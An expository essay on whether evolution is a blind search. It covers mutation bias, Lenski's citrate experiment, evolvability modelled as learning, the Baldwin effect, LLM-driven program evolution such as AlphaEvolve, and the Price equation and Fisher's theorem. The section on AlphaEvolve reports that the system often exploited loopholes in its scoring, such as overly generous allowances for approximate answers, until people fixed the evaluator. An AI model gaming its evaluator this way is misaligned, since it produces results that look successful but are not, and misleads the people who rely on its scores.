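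Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Is the Mutation Rate Lower in Genomic Regions of Stronger Selective Constraints?*, argued that many of these mutations were errors in reading the DNA. The data set contained far more mutations than the plant's known mutation rate would produce. The extra ones were concentrated in stretches where one letter repeats many times. Sequencing machines often misread these stretches, which are more common outside genes. Liu and Zhang found no such pattern in yeast, and none in humans after they allowed for other differences between regions. Another group made similar criticisms in *Nature* in 2023. Monroe and colleagues replied that mutations were still rarer inside genes when they used stricter filters.

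Even if Monroe and colleagues are right that the plant's mutations are biased, the bias involves no foresight. A mechanism that protects an essential gene from mutation prevents improvements to the gene as well as damage. The *Arabidopsis* study didn't test for foresight, such as a plant producing more water-saving mutations in a drying field. A bias can still make evolution's search more efficient if it concentrates mutations where they do less harm.

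### The bacteria that began to eat citrate

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical cells. Each day his laboratory moves 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where the cells multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before their sugar runs out. The flasks also contain several times as much citrate as sugar. *E. coli* can digest citrate, but normally can't take it in when oxygen is present. A cell that could take it in would have a large supply of food to itself.

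For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations made much use of the citrate. *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reported that cells able to grow on citrate had appeared in one population by generation 31,500. None had appeared in the other 11, although billions of mutations had occurred in each population by then. *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was switched off when oxygen was present. Later work showed that an accidental duplication of DNA had put a copy of the gene next to a switch that works when oxygen is present.

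One explanation for the long wait is that the final mutation is extremely rare. Another is that it only works, or only occurs, in cells that already have certain other mutations. The laboratory had frozen samples of every population at regular intervals, so Blount and colleagues could restart evolution from different points. They found no citrate eaters among 8.4 × 10^12 cells descended from the original ancestor, or among 9 × 10^12 from the population's first 15,000 generations. Cells from later generations produced citrate eaters significantly more often, though still rarely. Blount and colleagues concluded that by about generation 20,000 the population had acquired a mutation that made the ability to eat citrate more likely to evolve.

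Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) disputed how rare the change was. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, they gave bacteria citrate with little or no other food and left them much longer. They obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, the fastest within 12 generations. Further mutations improved the ability within 100 generations. They attributed the long delay in Lenski's flasks to the conditions of his experiment.

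These results are compatible. The first citrate eaters grow slowly on citrate, and in Lenski's experiment they had only a few hours a day to benefit before the next transfer. When citrate is almost the only food and there are weeks to use it, even a slight ability makes a large difference. Van Hofwegen and colleagues therefore strengthened the feedback for partial success, like making the clicks louder in Simon's safe. Their experiment shows that the ancestor could make the change quickly under strong selection, while the restarted populations show that under Lenski's conditions its chances depended on earlier mutations. The later usefulness of those mutations can't have helped them spread, because nothing in the process could take account of it, whereas a chemist reading the list of ingredients would have noticed the unused citrate on the first day.

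### Evolution and the engineer

Yudkowsky considers evolution a very inefficient optimiser, but a real one, because its products are far too improbable to arise from random draws. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) contrasts people, who can reason by simulation, with natural selection, which has to play everything out in reality. One commenter objected that human ancestors chose their mates with some foresight, so intelligent agents helped to produce humanity. Those choices did affect which genes spread, but they didn't determine which mutations the children had, and presumably few of these ancestors were thinking about the design of the species.

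Because natural selection has no foresight, a mutation that is useful only alongside another is unlikely to spread until the other is common. Suppose mutation B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to organisms that have mutation A. While 1 percent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 percent, and its chance of spreading to the whole population is 0.1 percent. Once every organism has A, that chance is about 10 percent. Yudkowsky therefore expects a complex adaptation to take perhaps a thousand generations for each part. A programmer can plan how parts will work together before any of them exist, and so can write a hundred in an afternoon.

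It's harder still if each change is harmful without the other, as with the key and the lock. Biologists call this a fitness valley. A population can cross one by luck if the second mutation occurs in a line that already has the first, before that line dies out. Suppose that, in an asexual population of 100,000, each change alone reduces fitness by 1 percent and both together raise it by 3 percent. With a mutation rate of one in 100 million, a crossing would take more than eight billion generations on average. An engineer who understood the problem would change the lock and the key at the same time.

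Evolution can be impractically slow even without such valleys. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) shows that on some fitness landscapes, a population that keeps improving one step at a time cannot reach even a local peak in any feasible time. Some of these landscapes have no two changes that are each harmful alone but helpful together. How common such landscapes are in nature is a separate question.

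Yudkowsky also pointed out that lineages do not learn from each other. If snakes evolve a better venom, foxes gain nothing from it. An engineer, however, can look at a snake's fang and apply the idea of a hollow needle in a hospital. Bacteria are a partial exception, since they often acquire genes from other species, and antibiotic resistance spreads this way. But they acquire a working gene, not a general lesson that would help them design a different one.

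Evolution tests many mutations at once, which makes the comparison look less one-sided. For one mutation to spread through 100,000 organisms over 768 generations takes about 77 million births, but the same births also test thousands of other mutations. In people, each child has about 60 new mutations, so the roughly 130 million children born each year have about 8 billion between them. The human genome has only about 9 billion possible single-letter changes, so most of those compatible with life probably occur in someone within a few years. Sex then combines useful mutations from different families, so they don't have to arise one after another in the same line.

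Evolution has also produced things that engineers can't match. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. But in his essay on optimisation, he argued that engineers use vastly less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species, and that they are catching up fast. His argument is fair as a claim about efficiency. Parallel trials help a population find solutions sooner, but they don't reduce the resources the search uses, because every organism still has to live and die. Someone who only asks which process has produced the more impressive machines may still choose evolution.

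Yudkowsky went further and wrote that a human planner who relied on random mutations would be like a primitive replicator among modern bacteria, which would eat it instantly. A commenter answered that the method might be worthwhile if each trial took little enough time and effort, or if the system were too complicated to understand. Chemists had already shown that random mutation could be useful for improving enzymes. In 1993, Keqin Chen and Frances Arnold wanted an enzyme to work in a solvent that normally left it barely active. They couldn't predict which changes would help, so they made random mutations in its gene, tested the results and repeated the process with the best ones. After a few rounds, the enzyme was 256 times as active in the solvent as the original. Arnold later shared a Nobel Prize for this approach. The mutations were random, as in nature, but Chen and Arnold had chosen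 the enzyme, the solvent and the test.

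## When variation is no longer blind

A mutation can occur without regard to what an organism needs and still have a good chance of helping, because its effect depends on how the organism's genes work together. Suppose an animal would do better with longer legs. If a separate gene sets the length of each leg, the animal needs four mutations, and the first alone would leave its legs uneven. If one gene scales all the legs together, a single mutation is enough, even though mutation is just as blind. *Intelligent design without a creator?*, an article from the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis research project, makes this point about limb lengths.

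Evolvability is a population's capacity to produce useful heritable variation. Natural selection can't favour a gene for its future benefits, so it is hard to see how selection could improve evolvability. One answer is that selection for present benefits sometimes produces an arrangement of genes that also suits later environments.

### How selection links genes

In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) proposed that evolvability comes from a kind of learning. A learner improves in small steps and gains knowledge that guides it in new situations. They argued that evolution may do the same because genes form networks. Some genes switch others on or off, and mutations change the strength of these connections, much as training changes the connections in a neural network.

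Suppose an organism has three traits, A, B and C, each either on or off. In one environment it does best with all three on. In a second it does best with only C on, and in a third with only A and B on. A and B always match, so a mutation that makes them switch together helps in every environment and scores +3. A and C match in the first environment and differ in the other two, so a connection between them scores 1 − 1 − 1, or −1. Selection will build a strong positive connection between A and B and a weak negative one between A and C. Afterwards, a mutation that switches A on will usually switch B on too.

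Neural networks that learn by association follow the same rule, which people often summarise as "cells that fire together wire together". In 2014 Watson and other colleagues showed that evolution and this kind of learning are mathematically equivalent in a model of gene networks. Their networks could store several patterns that had been fit in the past and produce them again. Each change to a connection spread because of the advantage it brought at the time.

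The weak connection between A and C may be a mistake. If the traits are unrelated, the connection reflects only a coincidence among three environments, and it will slightly hinder the organism when both traits need to be on. In machine learning this is called overfitting. A learner that overfits memorises accidental details of its training examples, so it keeps improving on those examples while getting worse at new ones.

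### Three insects out of eight

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested whether methods that reduce overfitting also work on evolution. Their simulated organisms were like a family of eight insects with four features, such as antennae and forewings, each of which had two useful forms. The simulation rewarded only three of the eight insects, one at a time. It repeatedly mutated a genotype and kept each mutation that improved the fit to the current target. Kouvaris and colleagues then started the evolved network from 5,000 random embryos to see which insects it tended to produce.

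The outcome depended on how often the target changed during 24 million generations. When it changed every two generations, the network produced a single compromise insect, which had the most common form of each feature but matched none of the targets. When it changed every four million, the network produced only the first target. When it changed every 40,000, the network produced all three targets and, less often, three other members of the family that had never been targets. No rate of change produced all eight members of the family.

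In a run where the target changed every 20,000 generations, the fit to the three targets kept improving, while the fit to the whole family improved at first and then got worse. Adding random noise to the targets delayed this overfitting. Reducing organisms' fitness in proportion to the squares of their connection strengths stopped the fit to the whole family from getting worse, but the network still failed to produce at least one of the eight insects. It produced all eight only when the reduction was proportional to the strengths themselves.

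The example with three traits shows why the form of the penalty matters. A penalty on the squares of the connection strengths shrinks strong connections more than weak ones, so it might reduce the real connection from 3 to 1.5 and the accidental one from −1 to −0.5, which leaves both in place. A penalty on the strengths themselves pulls every connection towards zero by the same amount. If that amount is 1, the real connection falls to 2 and the accidental one disappears. Real organisms face a penalty of this kind, because a cell has to make the proteins that carry its regulatory signals. The penalty also has to be about the right size, and when Kouvaris and colleagues nearly doubled it, the network learned nothing.

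So selection based only on fitness in the current environment can produce variation that suits environments the population has never encountered. The simulation made this easier because the eight insects were built from independent features, and a network with few connections suits such a set very well. If the features depended on each other in complicated ways, the same inductive bias toward few connections could do harm.

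### Goals that change piece by piece

Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) found in *Varying environments can speed up evolution* that a simulated population could reach a goal in fewer generations if the goal kept changing, provided that successive goals shared parts. The speedup was greater for harder goals.

In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved circuits for 100,000 generations, switching the goal every 20. One goal was to output "true" if exactly one of inputs x and y was true, or exactly one of w and z. Another replaced the first condition with x and y being equal. After a few thousand generations, the circuits could adapt to each switch with only one or two mutations, often within a single generation. Circuits that had evolved towards one fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations to adapt to a new one.

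The circuits that evolved under changing goals had a separate module for each part of the problem, and a few positions in their genomes acted as switches. A mutation at one of these positions turned a module that tested for difference into one that tested for equality. The circuits also adapted quickly to new goals that recombined the old parts or replaced a single part. They adapted to randomly chosen goals as slowly as the fixed-goal circuits did, or more slowly.

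*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* gives a case small enough to work out by hand. A structure turns two inputs into two outputs, and its first output is *a* times the first input plus *b* times the second. Under one goal, inputs of 1 and 1 must give a first output of 1, so a + b = 1. Many values of a and b satisfy this. Under the other goal, inputs of 1 and −1 must give a first output of 1, so a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfies both goals, and the first output then depends only on the first input. Suppose a and b start at zero and always move to the nearest values that meet the current goal. They reach 0.5 and 0.5 under the first goal, then 1 and 0 when the goal switches to the second. Under the first goal alone, they would have stayed at 0.5 and 0.5.

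The failure on random goals shows the limit of all these results. The process cannot anticipate needs, so it helps only if the future resembles the past, and it can do harm if the future differs. In three of the four conditions that Kouvaris and colleagues tested, the evolved network could not produce one of the eight insects, even after 2,500 further generations in which the embryo's genes mutated while the connections stayed fixed.

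Some evidence also comes from living organisms. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey made lineages of bacteria switch back and forth between two forms. They replaced lineages that failed to switch in time with copies of successful ones. One lineage evolved a stretch of repeated DNA that cells often miscopied, which made mutations there thousands of times more common. These mutations turned a gene on or off. They still occurred at random moments, but in a place where the lineage's history had made them likely to be useful. This experiment selected whole lineages for their ability to change, whereas Kouvaris and colleagues needed only selection between one mutant and its parent.

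### What evolution can learn

Simulations show that evolution can learn particular regularities. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which kinds it can learn in principle. He imagined an ideal rule, f, that gives the best response to every set of conditions an organism may meet. The organism's genes encode its actual rule, r, and

performance = Σ D(x) × f(x) × r(x)

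Here D(x) is how often the conditions x occur, and each response is either 1 or −1. An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that is always wrong scores −1. In each generation, selection compares a limited number of mutants over a limited number of experiences. It picks one that is clearly better than the parent if there is one, and otherwise one that is about as good. Valiant called a family of ideal rules evolvable if this process can get close to any of them without the time and resources growing exponentially with the number of conditions. (Biologists apply the word to populations, and Valiant applied it to what they have to learn.)

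Suppose a bacterium should make an enzyme only when sugar is present and the water is warm. Sugar, warmth and light each occur half the time, independently. A bacterium that always makes the enzyme scores −0.5. One that makes it in the light scores 0, one that makes it when there is sugar scores 0.5, and one that requires both sugar and warmth scores 1. Each rule is a small change from the one before and scores higher, so selection can reach the best rule in small steps. Valiant proved that rules that require every condition on a list to hold are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common.

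Suppose there are 20 signals, and the enzyme is useful when an odd number of a particular ten are present. A bacterium that responds to nine of the ten is right exactly half the time, the same as one that responds to a completely different set. There are about a million possible sets, and every wrong rule scores 0, so selection cannot favor one wrong rule over another. Valiant showed that rules like this are not evolvable. A learner that could examine individual cases would need only a little over 20 of them, because each case gives an equation and together they identify the set. Selection can't do this, because the number of offspring reflects only how well an organism's responses worked overall.

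Valiant's definition leaves out sex and changes in the environment, among other things. In *Adaptation, fitness landscape learning and fast evolution*, Reinitz, Vakulenko and colleagues used a different model with many genes and traits, and proved that under certain assumptions large populations can learn their fitness landscape to some extent. Neither result measures how much real populations have learned, but Valiant's shows that selection alone cannot learn some things that are easy to learn from examples.

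### Learning during a lifetime

When organisms can learn, evolution faces a different search problem. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated organisms that each had a small neural network with 20 possible connections. The network was useless unless all 20 were right. A separate gene controlled each connection and could fix it correctly, fix it wrongly or leave it undecided. Each organism repeatedly set its undecided connections at random and stopped if it found the one good network.

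Harvey (1993) repeated the simulation in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, with 1,000 organisms that could each make up to 1,000 trials. At the start, a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter were wrong and half were undecided. An organism with even one wrong gene could never succeed, so only 0.75^20 of them, or about 3 in 1,000, had any chance. Those three had about 13 undecided genes each, so each trial had about a 1 in 8,192 chance of success. Even so, the chance that at least one organism in the first generation would find the good network was roughly 40 percent.

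Without learning, only about one in 1,050 generations of 1,000 random organisms would find the correct set of connections. Learning improves the odds by adding trials. On any one trial, a connection has a one-half chance of being right, because a quarter of the genes fix it correctly and another half leave it to chance, which sets it correctly half the time. Each trial therefore has the same one in 2^20 chance of success as a new organism that can't learn, but takes far less time and energy.

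Learning also makes partial success count. An organism that found the network on trial i had a fitness of

1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) ÷ 1,000

so an early success was worth nearly 20 and a failure was worth 1. Harvey calculated the expected fitness of organisms with no wrong genes.

| Undecided genes | Expected fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1.14 |
| 14 | 1.57 |
| 12 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
| 8 | 15.23 |
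| 5 | 19.39 |
| 0 | 20 |

If the organisms could not learn, fitness would be 1 everywhere except at the single perfect genotype. With learning, an organism with 12 undecided genes does twice as well as one with 14, so selection can improve the genotype step by step. Hinton and Nowlan compared this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

The slope also helps a success to survive mating. Suppose a perfect organism that can't learn mates with an ordinary one, and the child takes half its genes from each. All ten genes from the ordinary parent have to be right, which happens once in 1,024 cases. If genes can be undecided, the child only has to avoid getting a wrong one among those ten, which happens about once in 18 cases (0.75^10). The version without learning never solved the problem.

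Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that wrong genes had disappeared by about generation 20 of the original simulation, when about 45 percent of genes were still undecided. In Harvey's runs, between 6 and 20 percent were still undecided at the end. Undecided genes persisted partly because having five of them rather than none changes fitness by only 3 percent, so selection has little left to act on. Harvey showed that the version of a gene that takes over is then a matter of chance, and is often the one the first successful organism happened to carry. Learning therefore speeds up this search early on but slows it near the end.

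Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. The organisms don't pass on what they have learned. Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that doing so would be very hard, because it would require working out which genetic changes would reproduce a learned connection, and the process by which genes build a brain is too complicated to reverse. Their organisms also have to recognise the good network when they find it, so some ability to judge success must evolve first.

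Houghton replaced learning with cooperation. He put 1,024 organisms into random groups of four, and a group succeeded if at least one member had the right version of each of the 20 genes. The average number of right genes per organism rose quickly from 6 to 16 and then more slowly, because a group whose members each have 16 already succeeds 97 percent of the time. So cooperation, like learning, can make a partial solution valuable.

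How much this effect matters in nature depends on what fitness landscapes would look like without it. Hinton and Nowlan called their example extreme and unrealistic. They concluded that the effect is of little interest to biologists who think natural landscapes already have gentle slopes, but important to those who doubt it. Evolution's success is weak evidence for such slopes, because learning and development may have helped create them.

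### When a language model proposes the changes

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the genetic changes themselves were still blind. Programmers who breed computer programs by simulated selection traditionally used blind changes too, and most random edits break a program. A language model trained on a lot of code can suggest edits that a programmer might make.

An early system of this kind was FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* (2024). It repeatedly gave a language model some of the best programs so far and prompted it to write a better one. One of the resulting programs built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. FunSearch evolved short functions and typically needed around a million samples from the model.

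Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change much longer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to code for computing on encrypted data, describes how it works:

1. A programmer writes instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is a separate program that gives each candidate a score.
2. The system picks earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
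3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The best programs that work correctly go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

To keep the search from settling too early, the system may divide its programs into separate populations or save the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

Novikov and colleagues (2025) reported that their system, AlphaEvolve, found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method that also worked for larger matrices, by applying it to blocks, dated from 1969 and needed 49. They also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known answer on about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's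 computers that recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on the matrix problem and a problem about packing spheres around a central sphere, removing one part of the system at a time. It did worse when it used only a small language model, so the quality of the proposals matters. It also did worse when it kept prompting the model to improve the original program instead of building on its best results, so selection matters too.

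Selection helps even a good proposer, for the same reason the clicks help the burglar. Suppose a program needs ten improvements, and the model finds the next one in 5 percent of its attempts. If the system keeps each improvement, it needs about 200 attempts. If it had to make all ten in a single attempt, with the same chance for each, it would need about 10^13 attempts. A language model can often make several improvements together, so the real gap is smaller.

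The evaluator supplies the measure of success, which neither the model nor selection can provide. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports a large set of experiments with AlphaEvolve, compares the evaluator to the fitness function in evolution and notes that the user typically provides it. A score that rises gradually lets the search build on partial progress. If an evaluator checked only whether a proof was complete, every failed proof would score the same, like the organisms in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation that couldn't learn. A flawed evaluator can also mislead the search. The mathematician Terence Tao, who took part in these experiments, wrote that the system often exploited loopholes, such as an overly generous allowance for approximate answers, and that people had to fix the scoring.

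Guiding a search can take a lot of human work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They often couldn't state these in advance and discovered them by looking at early results. Much of the search was for the right question, and counting the programs AlphaEvolve tried doesn't measure that work.

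Later systems have used far fewer samples. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) reported in *ShinkaEvolve* that their system needed only 150 to improve slightly on AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles of varying sizes into a square. The system discards proposals too similar to existing programs before testing them, and learns which of several language models is giving the most useful suggestions. The drop from a million samples to 150 is not a direct measure of the gain in efficiency, because FunSearch used its million on different problems and with a weaker model. Lange and colleagues also knew from AlphaEvolve's result that a better packing than the older record existed.

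Comparisons under equal conditions show more modest gains. *CodeEvolve* (2025, revised March 2026) describes an open system that did better than ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with the same budget. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine, although the two systems used different models and unequal amounts of computing. Another system, ThetaEvolve, can train its language model on the results of a search while the search is still running, whereas SOAR trains its model between rounds of puzzles. Past selection then affects new variation through the model's training as well as through the examples in its prompt.

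### Was every shortcut once a blind guess?

A language model's proposals are not blind, but the people who wrote its training data had to discover what they wrote. Campbell's 1960 thesis applies this reasoning to all knowledge, including creative thought. People and animals have shortcuts, such as vision, memory and reasoning, which save them from trying everything. According to Campbell, these shortcuts contain knowledge gained through earlier blind variation and selection, and they still involve some blind variation when they operate. For example, a ship's radar sends out beams blindly, and the echoes reveal rocks before the ship hits them.

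The simulated insects fit the first part of this well. Mutations in the connections between genes were blind, and selection kept the useful ones, which led to a network that tended to produce useful insects. The second part also holds, because mutations remained blind after the network had evolved this tendency.

Human creativity is harder to classify. Picasso made dozens of sketches for his painting *Guernica*. Simonton studied their order and found no steady progress towards the final picture, since Picasso often returned to earlier ideas after trying something new. The psychologist Robert Weisberg replied that Picasso had settled the basic composition in his first sketches and then worked within it. Both can be right, since someone with a firm overall plan may still have to guess at the details. But if they are, we can't decide from the sketches whether to call the whole process blind.

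Simonton's three measures of an idea were meant to settle such disputes. They are its probability (p), its usefulness (u) and the thinker's prior knowledge of that usefulness (v), all between 0 and 1. Sightedness, the opposite of blindness, is p × u × v, and creativity is (1 − p) × u × (1 − v). If u is 1 and p and v are both 0.9, sightedness is 0.81 and creativity is 0.01. If p and v are both 0.1 instead, the figures are reversed. The formulas guarantee that highly creative ideas can't be highly sighted, because increasing p or v raises sightedness and lowers creativity. Someone who thinks an expert's well-founded idea can be creative will reject this definition of creativity, and experiments on creative people wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

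Neural network training is a more serious problem for Campbell's thesis, because the training program calculates its changes instead of trying them blindly and keeping the good ones. A defender can answer that people found both this training method and the knowledge in the data by trial and error. But a defender could answer any counterexample this way, which makes this version of the thesis almost impossible to refute.

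Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025), in *Evolution by natural induction*, describe a possible exception in nature. They consider networks of interacting parts that are disturbed from time to time and whose connections give way slightly under stress. The connections under the most stress change the most, and the network gradually reorganises itself in a way that is equivalent to learning by association. Such a network could learn to solve difficult problems without any population of competing variants. Campbell could count the disturbances as blind variation, but stress determines how each connection changes, and nothing has to generate alternatives and retain the best. Watson and colleagues argue that some of the adaptation biologists credit to natural selection could arise in this way. That would count against Campbell only if living things actually gained useful shortcuts by it, which a model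 can't establish.

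## Whether natural selection maximises anything

AlphaEvolve's users have to write a program that scores each candidate. Nobody wrote one for natural selection, so if evolution has an objective, it must be implicit. It would be a quantity that an observer could use to predict what will happen, though nothing in the process represents it. The quantities usually proposed are survival, number of offspring, inclusive fitness and mean fitness.

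### Four candidates

Survival is the easiest candidate to rule out, because selection favours it only as far as it leads to offspring. A Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns and soon dies. A salmon that stayed at sea might live longer, but it would leave no young to inherit the habit.

Personal fitness, the number of offspring that reach adulthood, is a much better candidate for what natural selection maximises, but it has exceptions too. A worker honeybee usually leaves no offspring and spends her life helping the queen raise hers. Genes for helping can spread because the queen's offspring carry copies of them.

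The British biologist William Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness in 1964 to deal with such cases. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, explain how to calculate it. We start with the number of offspring an individual would have without social interactions. We then add the effects of its actions on everyone's number of offspring, including its own, and weight each effect by relatedness, r. This is 1 for the individual itself, 1/2 for a full sibling and 0 for a random member of the population. Help the individual receives doesn't count. By Hamilton's rule, a behaviour that costs c offspring and gives a relative b more will spread if

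rb − c > 0

If a bird gives up two chicks so that its full sister can raise five more, its inclusive fitness rises by 1/2 × 5 − 2, or 0.5, where 1/2 is their relatedness. The behaviour can spread even though it lowers the bird's personal fitness.

Mean fitness is the average number of offspring in a population, and it can be at its highest even when most individuals lack the fittest combination of genes. Where malaria is common, one copy of the sickle-cell gene gives protection, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. Suppose that, for every 10 children people with one copy have on average, people with none have 9 and people with two have 2. The gene settles at a frequency of 11 percent, which gives the highest mean fitness possible under random mating. But only 20 percent of people have the best combination, because when both parents have one copy, many of their children inherit none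 or two.

### A game that makes everyone worse off

Selection can also lower mean fitness. Suppose unrelated animals meet in random pairs, and each either helps its partner or doesn't. Helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. In this prisoner's dilemma, everyone gains 2 if everyone helps. But an animal that never helps does better by 1 than one that helps, whatever its partner does. Its descendants therefore spread until no helpers are left, and everyone gains 0.

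Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, points out that one kind of maximisation still holds in a similar case. If we assume that each individual acts as if to maximise its own fitness, we correctly predict that selfishness will increase. Once all are selfish, a lone helper would get −1, so each animal is doing as well as it can given what the others do. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that mean fitness is rarely at its highest in such an equilibrium and is sometimes at its lowest.

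According to Birch, mean fitness rises reliably in some simple models with a single gene, random mating, selection only on survival, and fitnesses that don't depend on how common each type is. But Patrick Moran showed in 1964 that mean fitness can fall when two genes are involved, even if no animal affects another's fitness. Selection depends only on how well the parents did with their combination of genes, and mating can break up a good combination.

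### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that describes all these cases. Gardner gives it in words and symbols, which amount to

ΔE(z) = cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is an individual's value for any trait, and w is its relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the average number. Δz is the difference in z between the individual and the average of its offspring. E is the average over all the parents, and cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. In words, the change in a trait's average equals a part due to selection plus a part due to differences between parents and offspring.

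Suppose two plants are 10 centimetres tall and leave one seedling each, while two others are 20 centimetres tall and leave three each. The average height is 15 centimetres and the covariance is 2.5. If every seedling grows to be 1 centimetre shorter than its parent, the second term is −1. The average therefore rises by 1.5 centimetres, to 16.5.

The equation doesn't identify a goal, because it is true of any trait and of changes in either direction. It even applies to things that don't reproduce. If a storm washes the small pebbles off a beach, the covariance term gives the rise in average size, although the change serves no goal. The equation takes the numbers of offspring as given and doesn't explain them. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, remarks that such statements on their own have "the arid character of accounting identities".

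### Fisher's theorem

Fisher had already found a result in 1930 that seemed to give selection a direction. His fundamental theorem of natural selection states that the increase in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness, which measures how much fitness varies because of heritable differences. It follows from the Price equation if the trait is g, the heritable part of relative fitness. The rest of fitness, e, is uncorrelated with g, so

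cov(w, g) = cov(g + e, g) = var(g)

A variance can't be negative, so natural selection never lowers mean fitness in Fisher's sense.

Biologists long took the theorem to mean that mean fitness always rises, and many rejected it when they found models in which it falls. Price showed in 1972 that Fisher had meant only part of the change. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) writes the total change as

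b · Δp + p′ · Δb

where p stands for the frequencies of the genes, p′ for their frequencies in the next generation, and b for their effects on fitness. Fisher's theorem covers the first part, in which the frequencies change and the effects stay the same. The second part comes from changes in the effects, which Fisher called deterioration of the environment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two parts can have opposite signs. Suppose half the animals help, and each animal leaves two offspring plus its payoff. Helpers leave 2.5 offspring and the others leave 3.5, so the mean is 3. In the next generation, the share of helpers falls from 50 to 41.7 percent. Fewer animals lose offspring by helping, which raises the mean by 0.083. This is Fisher's part, and it equals the genetic variance, 0.25, divided by the mean, because fitness here is measured in offspring rather than relative to the mean. But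 everyone also receives less help, which lowers the mean by 0.25. Mean fitness therefore falls by 0.167.

*A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020) reports that mathematical population geneticists now generally accept the theorem but doubt that it has any biological significance, because it describes only a partial change. Gardner thinks the theorem is important because that partial change is the part of evolution that produces adaptation. The calculation above supports the doubters, at least about mean fitness, because Fisher's partial change leaves out the help that animals lose when there are fewer helpers.

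### Rock, paper, scissors

The prisoner's dilemma at least has a final state. Suppose instead that three types of animal compete as in rock-paper-scissors, and the winner of each contest gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If half the population is rock, 30 percent is paper and 20 percent is scissors, rock gets −0.1 on average, paper gets 0.3 and scissors gets −0.2. Paper spreads, which favours scissors, and the spread of scissors then favours rock.

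Every gain is another animal's loss, so the mean payoff is always zero. Fisher's theorem still holds. If each animal leaves one offspring plus its payoff, the genetic variance in fitness at the start is 0.04, so selection adds 0.04 to mean fitness, while tougher competition takes away the same amount.

If the shares change smoothly, the population eventually returns to its starting mixture. No score that depends only on the mixture can rise all the way round, because it has to end where it began. An observer can predict this population very well without finding anything it maximises. (In a small population, chance may eliminate one type and end the cycle.)

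Real animals can behave like this. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that three types of male in a Californian lizard each became the most successful in turn. Aggressive males took mates from males that guarded a single female, males that looked like females sneaked past the aggressive males, and the guarding males kept out the ones that looked like females.

### Organisms as maximisers

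Grafen argues that the debate about mean fitness misses what most biologists mean by maximisation. Someone who asks why an eye has a certain shape is comparing shapes that an eye could have, whereas mean fitness compares gene frequencies that a population could have. He therefore writes the biologist's problem as

maximise f(φ), for φ in Φ

where φ is an individual's phenotype, or observable features, Φ is the set of phenotypes available to it, and f is fitness.

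He then connects this problem to the Price equation. Suppose that no possible gene is changing in frequency, and that no available phenotype would spread if an individual switched to it. In Grafen's simplest model, every individual must then have the best available phenotype. If some were fitter than others, genes associated with the difference would be changing in frequency. If all were equally fit but below the maximum, a better phenotype would spread.

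Grafen acknowledges that this result is obvious, and the model leaves out social behaviour and uncertainty. He aimed to state the reasoning precisely enough to extend it to harder cases. But the result describes a population that selection no longer changes, and doesn't show that a population will reach that state. The rock-paper-scissors population never settles there. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar makes a similar objection to Grafen's project, arguing that probably nothing closely related to fitness is maximised when fitness depends on how common each type is. Birch suggests looking for principles that hold under particular conditions, and then showing that those conditions held while a trait evolved. This seems the most reasonable approach, since a principle can be useful even if the counterexamples show that it isn't universal.

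For social behaviour, Levin and Grafen argue that organisms appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness. If the animals in the prisoner's dilemma are full siblings, Hamilton's rule gives 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Because this is positive, helping now spreads, and everyone's payoff rises from 0 to 2. Inclusive fitness is a better candidate for what organisms appear designed to maximise than the number of offspring, because it counts only what an individual causes. The number of offspring also depends on how much help an animal's siblings give it, which the animal can't control.

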